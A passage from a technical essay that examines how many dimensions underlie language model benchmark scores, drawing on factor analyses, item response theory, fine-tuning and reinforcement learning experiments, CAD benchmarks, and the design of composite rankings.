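The prediction assumes that all pairs of scores correlate equally and that average scores follow a normal distribution. Keeping the top half of a normal distribution reduces its variance to 1 − 2/π, or 36%, of the original. Variance along the general dimension shrinks to that level, while variance along the others stays the same and so makes up more of the total. The predictions are rough but large enough to account for most or all of the increase. Strong models need not have more specialised abilities than weak ones for this to happen, because it follows from their differing less in general strength.

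The increase is not universal. On 31 benchmarks from Epoch AI's collection, Wang found an ED of 7.1 for 49 models and 5.7 for the stronger ones. The smaller number of models could explain this drop, since removing half the models would lower the ED of even random scores from about 19 to about 14.

Sha and Zhao sorted the 4,576 leaderboard models by average score and computed ED for 500 neighbours at a time. ED fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 at the top. The rise is statistically significant (95% interval 0.81 to 1.35). Sha and Zhao attribute the fall to scores becoming more positively correlated, and the rise to more varied training methods among the best models.

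That account of the fall is doubtful, because neighbours in this ranking have similar average scores. As with Krakauer's leftover scores, this pushes the correlations below zero. If six scores have equal variances and the same total for every model, their correlations average −0.2. ED ignores the signs of correlations, so a value of 1.40 could reflect one strong trade-off, perhaps between following instructions and everything else. At the two ends of the ranking, 500 neighbours probably cover a wider range of average scores, which allows more positive correlations. The sorting itself may therefore produce part of the fall and rise. The correlations within each group would show whether it does.

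### Item response theory

Principal components treat a score as a straight-line function of ability, but the chance of answering a question correctly levels off at both ends. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, builds that curve into the analysis. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes the three-parameter version:

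p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability, and c is the chance of guessing correctly. Suppose two multiple-choice questions each have four options, so c = 0.25, and both have a = 1.

| Ability θ | Chance of success, b = 0 | Chance of success, b = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 34% | 26% |
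| 0 | 63% | 29% |
| 2 | 91% | 45% |

One ability explains both columns, even though the harder question barely separates the two weaker models.

If one ability isn't enough, the multidimensional form gives each model several, and the analyst has to decide how they combine. In a compensatory model they add up, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another:

p = σ(w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ − d), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

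The weights w show how much the question draws on each ability, and d is its difficulty. In a non-compensatory model, each ability has its own chance of success, and the chances multiply:

p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂).

Suppose one model has abilities of 3 and −1, and another has 1 and 1. With equal weights of 1 and d = 2, the compensatory formula gives both a 50% chance of success. The non-compensatory formula, with both difficulties at zero, gives the first model 26% and the second 53%. A CAD task scored per attempt is closer to the non-compensatory case, because good design cannot make up for code that crashes.

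### Two abilities in planning tasks

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether planning involves one ability or several. They used eight kinds of questions, 1,040 in total, including which actions are possible in a given situation and which conditions must be met at some point on every route to the goal. Eleven models from three families answered directly, after step-by-step reasoning, and with files for keeping notes.

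A non-compensatory model with two abilities predicted 86.1% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 84.7% for a model with one ability. One of the two abilities concerned single actions and their immediate effects, and the other concerned which situations a plan can or must reach. A compensatory model with two abilities predicted answers only slightly better than the one-ability model. Huang and colleagues conclude that strength in one ability cannot fully offset weakness in the other.

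The comparison doesn't establish that, because their compensatory model adds the two abilities without weights:

p = σ(θ₁ + θ₂ − d).

The sum θ₁ + θ₂ is the same for every question, so it amounts to a single ability, and the model could never do much better than the one-dimensional version. A fair test would let each kind of question weight the two abilities differently.

One of the criteria for choosing two dimensions is also unreliable. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) penalises a statistical model by its number of parameters times the logarithm of the sample size. The published values imply a sample size of nine, which matches neither the number of models nor the number of answers. With a sample size of ten or more, one dimension would have the better BIC. The better predictions on held-out answers are still good evidence that a single number doesn't fully describe planning, but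 they don't show how the abilities combine.

### Four axes for models and people

Adding a different kind of test-taker, such as humans, can reveal dimensions that don't appear in data from models alone. Most people solve abstract visual puzzles almost perfectly but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions. Many language models show the opposite pattern, and no single axis can produce both rankings. In September 2026, researchers therefore extended Epoch AI's single-number capability index to four axes and added nine human groups, ranging from average people to committees of experts.

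The fitted axes were fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long, multi-step tasks), and "legacy QA" (older question-answering benchmarks). The statistical model was compensatory, meaning that strength on one axis could offset weakness on another. A non-compensatory version failed to converge, and a partially compensatory version predicted worse.

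Only 6% of the table had scores, about six per test-taker, and without further assumptions repeated runs produced two different sets of axes. The researchers first imposed a strict ordering of human groups, under which an expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist on every axis, but the runs still disagreed. They then added a mild expectation that each release in a model family improves on the last, and with both assumptions all the runs found the same axes. Fitting three axes with the same assumptions still gave two solutions, so the choice of four partly reflects what makes the fit stable.

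The four-axis model predicted left-out scores far better than a single-axis model, by about 1,000 ± 33 units of log-likelihood, and only about 107 of those units came from the added assumptions. This is strong evidence against a single axis for the combined population, but it doesn't show how much the extra axes would help for language models alone.

The positions along the axes were less certain. Four of the ten runs placed the human groups and 18 older or small models differently, with the human groups 2.7 units lower on the agentic axis on average. Both solutions fitted the scores equally well, so the data don't favor either one. The legacy axis may also partly reflect when people stopped running certain tests, because the eight benchmarks that define it most clearly had no results for models released after mid-2024.

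*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) also chose four dimensions, after comparing versions of its statistical model with one to twelve. Each dimension is tied to a particular benchmark. The model does not assume that the dimensions are independent, and several of them correlate. The one tied to BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, correlates at more than 0.5 with the one tied to MATH.

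### Three factors from 858 questions

Even in a large table with no missing scores, the choice of questions still influences the number of dimensions found. In *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference*, Huang and Gu (2026) analysed 5,055 models' answers to 858 questions from six benchmarks. They chose three factors because that solution was stable across random splits of the data and easy to interpret.

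| Factor | Main source of questions | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | GSM8K | 237 |
| Procedural commonsense | HellaSwag and WinoGrande | 226 |
| Misconception resistance | TruthfulQA | 154 |

These factors largely follow the boundaries between benchmarks, so they may reflect format as well as ability. GSM8K questions require working out a number, while the other benchmarks are multiple-choice. The mix of questions also affects which factors can be detected. A factor that mainly affects TruthfulQA improves the fit to 154 questions here, but would be hard to detect if the table contained only five of them.

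Even with 858 questions, the analysis could not establish which model was best on any factor. Huang and Gu computed intervals for the ranks of the top five models on each factor. Every interval included first place, and many spanned dozens or hundreds of ranks. The method is conservative, since its 95% intervals for all ranks covered the true values in every simulation, but small differences between the leaders are still weak evidence that one model is better than another.

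### Separating capability from size

A general factor could also mostly reflect model size. Kearns tested this on 4,395 leaderboard models and 19 BBH subtasks, which range from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. An ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor. Kearns then built a "structured capabilities" model, in which each ability depends on the logarithm of the language model's size and scores follow an item response theory curve. The dominant factor disappeared, and Kearns concluded that it had been a proxy for size.

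| Statistical model | Shares of the largest factors |
|---|---|
| Straight-line, size left out | 72%, 16% |
| Curved, size left out | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Curved, size included | 41%, 36%, 14% |

The middle row undermines that conclusion, because the curve alone splits the dominant factor and adding size changes almost nothing. Even the original factor was an imperfect proxy for size, which explained only 47% of its variation. These shares, like Burnell and colleagues' three factors, don't rule out a strong shared dimension.

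In Kearns's preliminary analysis, the subtasks had an average rank correlation of 0.64, which fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicted. The same adjustment lowered the first principal component's share of the variance from 62% to 49% and raised the number of components that passed parallel analysis from five to six. Size therefore accounts for some of the shared dimension, but much of it remains among models of equal size.

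Including size did improve AIC and BIC, two criteria that balance fit against complexity. Kearns also used the structured model to predict scores on subtasks left out of the fit. Its average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for principal components, but the difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single subtask. As Kearns acknowledges, the analysis is observational, so it can't show how changing only a language model's size would affect the separate abilities.

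## Experiments that change training or tools

Score tables fit both of Epoch AI's explanations of the common dimension, but the two predict different effects of training. If a single "deep" ability drives performance on every task, then training that makes a model better at mathematics should also make it better at coding and reading. If the common dimension is "contingent", developers have to develop each ability separately, and mathematics training should leave the other scores unchanged. Telling the two apart requires an experiment that trains a model on one ability and measures the others.

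The history of AI has examples of both. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, was better than any human at Go and useless for everything else. Early large language models were trained only to predict text, yet they overtook specialised systems on many language tasks. For current models, Epoch AI sees the "Claudiness" component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as possibly stronger evidence. Epoch AI suggests checking whether scores on an unusual benchmark, absent from the training data, still follow the common dimension. But this check would only add another correlation, and outsiders can't tell which tasks are unusual for a model because they don't know what it was trained on.

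### Giving every model the same preparation

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, a 2024 paper by Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, describes how differences in training can distort comparisons between language models. Developers increasingly include data that resembles benchmark tasks in a model's early training. The data doesn't contain the test questions, so using it isn't cheating, but it can make one family of models look more capable than another that was trained on less of it. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt propose fine-tuning every model on the same task data before testing it.

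Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuned 61 open models separately on each of 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models. Each time, they started from the original model, trained it for five passes through the benchmark's training set, kept the version that did best on separate validation questions, and ran that version on the test.

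| | As released | After equal preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Kendall correlation, all pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Average within a subject | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Average between subjects | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| First component's share, all models | 70% | 86% |
| First component's share, Qwen models | 74% | 93% |

Ignoring ties, a Kendall correlation of 0.52 means that two benchmarks rank about 24% of model pairs in opposite orders, and 0.76 means about 12%. Equal preparation therefore halved the disagreement. The correlation rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. NQ-Open, a test of factual questions, had seemed to measure something different because its average correlation with the other benchmarks was only 0.23. After preparation, that average was 0.74.

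The share of variation outside the first component fell from 30% to 14%. Some of the apparent extra dimensions in a table of released models evidently come from unequal training on the benchmark tasks.

Fine-tuning might have created the agreement instead of uncovering it. To check, Zhang and colleagues collected text written in 2025, after all the models were released, and measured each model's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. Among models without instruction tuning, the perplexity ranking before fine-tuning had an average Kendall correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings afterward, so the common order already existed. For instruction-tuned models the correlation was only 0.51, probably because instruction tuning makes models worse at predicting ordinary text.

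The 86% is probably still higher than it would be for models of similar strength, because the models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, a factor of 200. This range is the same in both columns of the table, so it doesn't explain why the first component's share rose, but it inflates both shares. The Qwen analysis has the same problem, since its models' sizes differ by a factor of 28. Repeating the comparison with models of equal size would show how much of the common dimension remains.

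The choice of benchmarks matters too. Most are multiple-choice tests, and only two require the model to write its own answer. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning behaved oddly, for example by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. The results may not hold for long tasks such as building a CAD model, which often have no training set.

Even for these benchmarks, the experiment measures what models can reach after tuning, which is of little use to someone who wants to use a model as released. It also doesn't test transfer, because it scored each fine-tuned model only on the benchmark that model was trained for. Fine-tuning for a mathematics benchmark might not improve scores on a medical one. The results suggest that both explanations are partly right, in that models need separate preparation for each task but their scores afterwards depend mostly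 on one quantity.

Scores before tuning are a poor guide to that quantity. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports that untuned models' scores on common knowledge tests correlate only weakly with their HealthBench results after instruction tuning. HealthBench is a set of open-ended health questions. *No Second Run* (2026) compares snapshots taken during pretraining. In one group, fine-tuning moved the top-ranked snapshot to third and the sixth-ranked one to first. Snapshots of one model can be so close in strength that small differences or noise are enough to reorder them.

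### Practice without a training set

When models receive equal preparation, their results also depend on the practice material. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned a small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of several sources. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the source.

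Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the attempts that earn a reward more likely. In the first stage, the model practises on the single known question and learns the answer format the test requires. In the second, which doesn't use the correct answers, the model answers each benchmark question repeatedly and is rewarded for answers that match its most common one.

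Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives no single wrong answer more than 15% of the time. Training then pushes the model towards giving the correct answer every time, because that is its most common answer. If its most common answer is wrong, training pushes its accuracy on that question towards zero. The second stage mainly makes a model consistent, so a score that rises sharply was low partly because the model didn't reliably give its most common answer.

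Wang and Heckel applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. In published results, the fine-tuned versions beat the original by an average of 27 points. After all the models had the same practice, the gap nearly disappeared, although DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a stronger model's solutions, kept its lead. In a separate comparison, models' rankings on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, differed greatly before the practice and were much more alike after it.

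Memorising the benchmark doesn't seem to explain these results, because the models trained on only half of the MATH500 questions scored almost as well on the other half.

The 27-point gap may be partly due to different testing conditions, because the original scores come from several papers. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task, not better reasoning. I think that goes slightly too far, because their method is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, so it gave the original model a little of the training that many of its fine-tuned versions had already received. The result does show that the ability was easy to bring out. Two models can therefore have different mathematics scores even though they would be nearly equal after a little more training.

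### Adding a coding agent

An experimenter can also keep the model the same and change its tools. Li and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on RealCADBench's 25 assemblies, first directly and then inside the coding agents Codex and Claude Code. The agents could run and revise their programs but had no special tools for CAD.

| System | Ran | Solid overlap | Surface overlap | Judge (0–100) |
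|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 0.210 | 0.097 | 76.3 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 100% | 0.282 | 0.116 | 69.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88% | 0.267 | 0.106 | 60.2 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 88% | 0.273 | 0.086 | 61.8 |

Codex raised GPT-5.5's executability by 16 points and improved both overlap scores, but the judge score fell by 7 points. Li and colleagues suggest that an agent can fix errors in the code without correcting the main design decision.

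The fall in the judge score may instead come from a change in which designs count. GPT-5.5 alone completed 21 assemblies, while Codex completed all 25. If the judge scored every completed design, and Codex's versions of the original 21 were just as good as before, the four additional designs would explain the whole drop if they averaged

(25 × 69.35 − 21 × 76.33) / 4 = 32.7.

That score is low, but these are the four assemblies on which GPT-5.5 alone failed. When failures count as zero, the judge score rises from 64 to 69.

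The same explanation doesn't work for the improvement in solid overlap. To account for it, the four additional designs would need an average overlap of 0.66, more than twice the average of any system in the table, so Codex must have improved the shapes of some assemblies that GPT-5.5 could already complete.

With Claude Code, executability stayed at 88%, surface overlap fell, and the judge score rose slightly. In the other comparison, surface overlap rose and the judge score fell, so there is no sign of a consistent trade-off. With 25 assemblies, differences of a few points can easily be chance. The agents also had more opportunity to work on each design than the models alone, and Li and colleagues did not match the computing budgets.

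The clearest result is that a change in tools alone raised executability by 16 points. This fits the repair experiment on Blender programs, in which the designs from programs that crashed were about as good as those from programs that ran. Executability has some causes of its own, since a developer can improve it by letting the model see its error messages.

### Training on mathematics alone

The most direct way to compare the deep and contingent explanations is to train a model on one skill and test it on others. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, rewarding correct final answers. They tested both models on 18 benchmarks, 14 of them outside mathematics. The table shows six of the 18.

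| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ToolUse (operating software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

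The results don't fit the strict form of either explanation. Qwen became better at programming and planning without any training on them, which shouldn't happen if developers have to train every ability separately. It also became worse at using tools and following instructions, so training doesn't seem to only raise or lower one ability.

Outside mathematics, Qwen improved on eight tests and declined on six, while Gemma improved on four and declined on ten. Their scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14 tests. Some of these changes are tiny, and Gemma's mathematics scores rose by only about 2 points on average, compared with 12 for Qwen. Gemma's results are therefore weak evidence about what happens when a model gets much better at mathematics.

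Mathematics and programming scores seem more closely related to each other than to scores for following instructions. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training data without adding training steps, its score on CodeContests, a programming test, rose from 23.6 to 30.2. All four mathematics scores also rose, including AIME 2024 from 33.1 to 46.2. The score for following instructions fell further, to 56.7.

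But whether mathematics and programming scores improve together can depend on the training method. Cheng and colleagues also trained the original Qwen model to imitate 40,000 mathematics solutions written by a larger model. Its AIME 2024 score rose to 63.0, far above the score after reinforcement learning, while its LiveCodeBench score fell from 29.4 to 18.8. Its scores on two tests outside mathematics dropped to 0.0. The model is unlikely to have lost all the relevant knowledge, and had probably stopped giving answers in a form that the tests could score.

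Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed effects of reinforcement learning by the strategies a model chooses. Solving a problem by algebra and searching through all the cases are different strategies, for example. In their simplified mathematical model, let S be the strategies that training favours for a new problem, M the strategies that work on it, and π₀ the original model's probability of choosing from a given set. In an idealised limit, the chance of choosing a working strategy after training is

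π₀(S ∩ M) / π₀(S).

Suppose the original model chooses among three strategies with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and training eliminates the third without changing the ratio between the other two. If only the first strategy works on a new problem, the chance of choosing it rises from 50% to 50/80, or 62.5%. If only the third works, the chance falls from 20% to zero. The same training can help the model on one task and make it fail another, even though it executes each strategy as well as before.

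The evidence for this account is indirect but reasonable. On 240 questions with 16 answers each, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. If the account is right, a lower score after training may mean the model has stopped using a method it is still capable of using. This could also explain why brief practice closes large gaps between models.

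Even two ways of scoring the same task can respond differently to training. Mathematics training raised Qwen's single-attempt accuracy on MATH500 from 73.0% to 87.1%, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 97.8% to 96.6%, a drop of six problems out of 500. Both measures rose on BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved.

Earlier studies also found partial transfer. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) covers six domains. Mathematics, coding and science scores rose clearly after training on other domains, while logic, simulation and table-reading scores rose mainly after training on the same domain. The paper suggests that models learn a lot about the first three domains in pretraining, so almost any further training helps them use it. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM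 Capabilities?* (2025) compares more than 20 open models that are strong at mathematics. Only some had also improved on other tasks, but the models differ in much more than their mathematics training.

### Rewarding one CAD measure

*Text2CAD-Bench* concludes that optimising for one dimension does not transfer to the others. Reinforcement learning can test this directly because the developer chooses which measure to reward.

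In *CADENA*, Kabisov, Savrasov and colleagues (2026) trained a model that rebuilds a three-dimensional shape as a CAD program, one operation at a time. They ran the training twice from the same starting model, rewarding solid overlap in one run and a surface-match score in the other. The surface-match score compares the direction of the surface as well as its position. A many-sided prism can fill almost the same volume as a cylinder, but its flat faces lower the surface match. The table shows the results on 1,000 mechanical parts.

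| Reward | Invalid | Solid overlap | Median Chamfer distance | Surface match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 4.9% | 0.803 | 0.149 | 0.686 |
| Solid overlap | 0.3% | 0.875 | 0.122 | 0.703 |
| Surface match | 2.0% | 0.759 | 0.304 | 0.729 |

The reward for overlap improved all four measures. The reward for surface match improved the surface-match score the most, but it lowered overlap and doubled the Chamfer distance. Overlap also fell on two other sets of parts, so the drop is unlikely to be specific to one test set.

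Part of this asymmetry probably comes from how the two measures are defined. A shape with perfect overlap must have the right surfaces, but the surface match accepts points that are out of place by up to 5% of the side length of the box around the part, so a model can score well on it with the right directions and slightly wrong positions. A program that failed to run earned no overlap reward, so the training rewarded working code as well as accurate shapes. The drop in invalid programs is therefore not evidence that precision by itself makes code more reliable.

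Rewarding only working code would probably be much worse. Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *ConCAD*, warn that it can lead a model to write code that always runs but produces trivial shapes, such as a plain cube. Text2CAD shows a similar pattern of near-perfect executability and tiny overlap, but for a different reason.

Zhai and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model to write CAD programs from single images, and tried separate rewards for overlap and for design relations. Every version also received a small reward for code that runs. The relations reward checks the code for features such as symmetry and repeated patterns. A separate test measures relations in the finished solid, such as whether two cylinders share an axis. This test comes closer to measuring design understanding than overlap does.

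| Reward | Solid overlap | Design relations |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.717 | 0.903 |
| Overlap | 0.700 | 0.897 |
| Design relations | 0.654 | 0.908 |
| Both | 0.734 | 0.913 |

At most 2% of the programs failed in any version, so selection of easy cases can have little effect on these scores. But the differences in design relations are too small to interpret. When Zhai and colleagues varied the weight of the relations reward in the combined version, the relations score was 0.919 at the lowest weight and 0.899 at the highest, the opposite of what one would expect if the reward were raising the score. The overlap reward also did not raise overlap, so that run cannot show whether gains in overlap transfer.

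The only large effect was a drop in overlap from 0.717 to 0.654 when the reward covered only design relations. As *Text2CAD-Bench* would predict, training for design understanding did not also improve precision. But the version rewarded for both scored highest on both, so the two measures don't have to trade off when the reward includes both.

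## What a single-number ranking keeps and loses

A composite score combines several scores into one number, usually by averaging them. Most public rankings use one, and people usually justify this by pointing to the strong common dimension in large score tables. A composite can follow each of its parts more closely when the parts correlate more strongly.

### How closely a composite follows its parts

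Take two scores that correlate at ρ, and rescale each to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A composite with positive weights w₁ and w₂ is w₁s₁ + w₂s₂, and its correlation with the first score is

(w₁ + w₂ρ) / √(w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂ρ).

The correlation with the second score is the same expression with the weights exchanged. Moving weight towards one score raises the correlation with it and lowers the correlation with the other, so the weaker of the two correlations is highest when the weights are equal. Both are then

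(1 + ρ) / √(2 + 2ρ) = √((1 + ρ) / 2).

Sha and Zhao call this value the ceiling, because no positive weights can raise the weaker correlation above it. The last column of the table gives the share of model pairs that an equally weighted composite puts in the same order as either test, assuming normally distributed scores. Guessing would match 50% of pairs.

| Correlation between the two tests | Ceiling | Pairs in the same order |
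|---|---|---|
| +0.96 | 0.99 | 95% |
| +0.73 | 0.93 | 88% |
| 0 | 0.71 | 75% |
| −0.64 | 0.42 | 64% |

The first row applies to BBH and MMLU-Pro, which are nearly interchangeable on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The second row uses the median correlation between benchmarks in Epoch AI's table, and the last row uses the correlation between MATH and MuSR in Sha and Zhao's 188-model subset. On the full leaderboard, MATH and MuSR correlate positively, and the ceiling for that pair is 0.87. These are Spearman correlations, but the formula is for Pearson's r, so the ceilings are exact only for a composite that averages ranks.

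With k scores that all correlate at r, an equally weighted average correlates with each of them at

√((1 + (k − 1)r) / k),

which is the square root of the first principal component's share. For three uncorrelated scores it is √(1/3), or 0.58. If executability, precision and design understanding really were independent, their average would account for only a third of the variation in each.

An average can even correlate negatively with one of its components. On L4 of *Text2CAD-Bench*, an equally weighted composite of the three rescaled measures for successful outputs would correlate at +0.76 with executability, +0.71 with the judge's "Overall" score and −0.50 with the feature score. The last correlation is negative because the other two measures both correlate negatively with the feature score and together outweigh it. Anyone using this composite to find the model with the best design features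 would tend to pick one that does poorly on them, though seven models are too few to expect the same result elsewhere.

### Changing the weights

Sha and Zhao tested how much a ranking depends on its weights by drawing 10,000 random sets of weights for the six leaderboard benchmarks. The model that leads with equal weights lost first place in 38% of the trials, and 23 different models came first at least once.

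Many of those weights were very uneven. Sha and Zhao made every combination of weights equally likely, so the heaviest benchmark got 41% of the total on average and the lightest about 3%. When they kept the weights closer to equal, typically within about five percentage points of an equal share of 17%, the leader changed in 12% of trials. With extremely uneven weights, it changed in 63%.

The model that ranks first under equal weighting ranks 441st out of 4,576 on MATH, which is still in the top tenth. Sha and Zhao describe it as far from the best at any individual capability, but its rank on one benchmark doesn't establish that.

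The overall order is much more stable than first place. Removing MMLU-Pro moved the leader to fourth, but nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten and only about 3% of model pairs changed order. Keeping only MATH, MuSR and the instruction-following test IFEval reversed about 8% of pairs and replaced half of the top ten. Sha and Zhao conclude that the choice of benchmarks matters more than the weights, but leaving out a benchmark is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so the two choices aren't really separate.

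Rankings of a few models often change less than rankings of thousands, probably because neighbouring models' scores are further apart. *StoreBench* (2026), which tests agents that run an online shop, finds the same top four among seven models under three sets of weights. *FinTrace* (2026) averages nine measures of how well 13 models use financial tools. Leaving out any one measure gives a Kendall correlation of at least 0.974 with the original ranking, which for 13 models means that at most one pair changes order. The ranking in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) is less stable. The same models made up the top four under every composite rule, but the order of the first three depended on the weights.

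Averaging also cancels some of the noise in individual measures. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ranked 15 models on a summarization task using three versions of the prompt. The composite rankings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.683 across the versions, compared with 0.615 for a single measure. This modest improvement is a reason to combine measures that are meant to capture the same thing.

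### How RealCADBench's average chooses a winner

Although Li and colleagues advise against a single score, they also report a composite for *RealCADBench*, the Profile Average:

P = (E + G₁ + G₂ + J/100) / 4,

where E is executability, G₁ and G₂ are solid and surface overlap, and J is the judge score. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest Profile Average, 0.551, without leading on any component. It ranks second on both kinds of overlap and on the judge score, and third on executability. Rewarding a model that is good at everything is a reasonable aim for a composite, but Gemini leads GPT-5.5 by only 0.003, and that lead depends on how the formula handles failures.

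E covers every task, while the other three terms each cover only designs with a score for that measure. A failed program therefore lowers E but is left out of the other three. The next table estimates the effect of counting failures as zero in every term by multiplying each model's average quality scores by its average executability. This is only approximate because both vary between the four kinds of input.

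| Model | Profile Average | With failures as zero |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.551 | 0.512 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.548 | 0.526 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.532 | 0.498 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.420 | 0.200 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 0.384 | 0.227 |

GPT-5.5 moves into first place, and Kimi K3 falls behind Doubao.

The published formula can even raise a model's score when one more of its programs crashes. Suppose Kimi K3 attempts 100 tasks and 34 of its programs run, with quality terms that add up to 1.34 on average. One of those designs has a solid overlap of 0.30, a surface overlap of 0.10 and a judge score of 55 (counted as 0.55), for a total of 0.95. If that program had crashed instead, E would fall by 0.010, but the averages of the quality terms over the remaining 33 designs would rise by a total of about 0.012, so the Profile Average would go up.

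Equal weights also don't give the components equal influence. Executability ranges from 0.21 to 0.93 across the nine models, but surface overlap only from 0.09 to 0.17. So executability accounts for 59% of the variation in the Profile Average, the judge score for 27%, solid overlap for 10% and surface overlap for 4%. Readers can learn almost nothing about thin walls and fine details from this composite. Rescaling each measure to the same standard deviation would even out the influence, but the scores would then depend on which models were in the table.

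How an average handles missing results can matter more than its weights. In *CogArena* (2026), which runs behavioural experiments on AI agents, the ranking was the same under four sets of weights. But one Qwen model's score rose from 26.4 to 48.3 when the average left out sessions that the benchmark could not measure.

### Averaging, multiplying and setting minimums

In an average, a high score on one measure can make up for a low score on another. Multiplying the scores or requiring a minimum on each limits this, as an example with two invented models shows.

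| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Code runs | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Precision | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Design understanding | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Product | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| At least 0.5 on every measure | No | Yes |

Model A ranks first by average score because its reliable code makes up for its poor precision. Model B ranks first by the product of the scores and is the only model that meets the minimum.

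Averaging counts a gain of 0.05 the same on every measure, while multiplication counts proportional gains. Raising Model A's executability from 0.95 to 1 would increase its product by 5%, while raising its precision from 0.30 to 0.35 would increase it by 17%. Multiplication also partly removes the problem of unequal ranges, because doubling every model's score on one measure doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged. But a single zero makes the product zero, however high the other scores are. A minimum standard is easier to explain to a user, though it treats 0.49 as a failure and 0.51 as a success.

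The harmonic mean gives low scores extra influence without reducing the result to pass or fail. It is 0.52 for Model A and 0.63 for Model B. *PRISM-VLM* (2026) uses the harmonic mean to rank 42 small models that process images and text. Rankings by the ordinary average, the geometric mean and the lowest score each had a Spearman correlation of at least 0.94 with the original ranking. The choice of rule can therefore matter a great deal for a lopsided model like A while hardly changing the overall ranking.

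Any rule that starts from a model's average scores can't show whether the model meets both standards on the same designs. Suppose two models each make precise designs half the time and functional designs half the time. If the first model's precise designs are also its functional ones, half of its designs are usable, while the second model has no usable designs if none of its precise ones are functional. Averaging or multiplying the two scores gives the same result for both models. To tell them apart, a benchmark has to check both standards on each design, as *MUSE* does with joint success.

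### The case for one number

Epoch AI makes the best-developed argument for a single number. Its Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models and benchmarks on one scale, mainly to track progress over time. According to *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks tend to reach their maximum scores within one to three years, so no single test can compare models over a longer period.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. It is item response theory with whole benchmarks in place of single questions:

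score = σ(α(C − D)).

σ is the same logistic curve as before, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets the curve's steepness. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Models that took several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that took only one. Suppose α is 1 for an old benchmark and a new one. An early model scores 50% on the old benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. A later model scores 88% on the old benchmark and 27% on the new one, so its capability is two units above the old benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the new one's. The new benchmark is therefore three units harder. If a third model scores 50% on the new benchmark, it is three units more capable than the early model, even though the two never took the same benchmark.

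Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Capability accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. These figures measure how well the equation matches the scores used to fit it.

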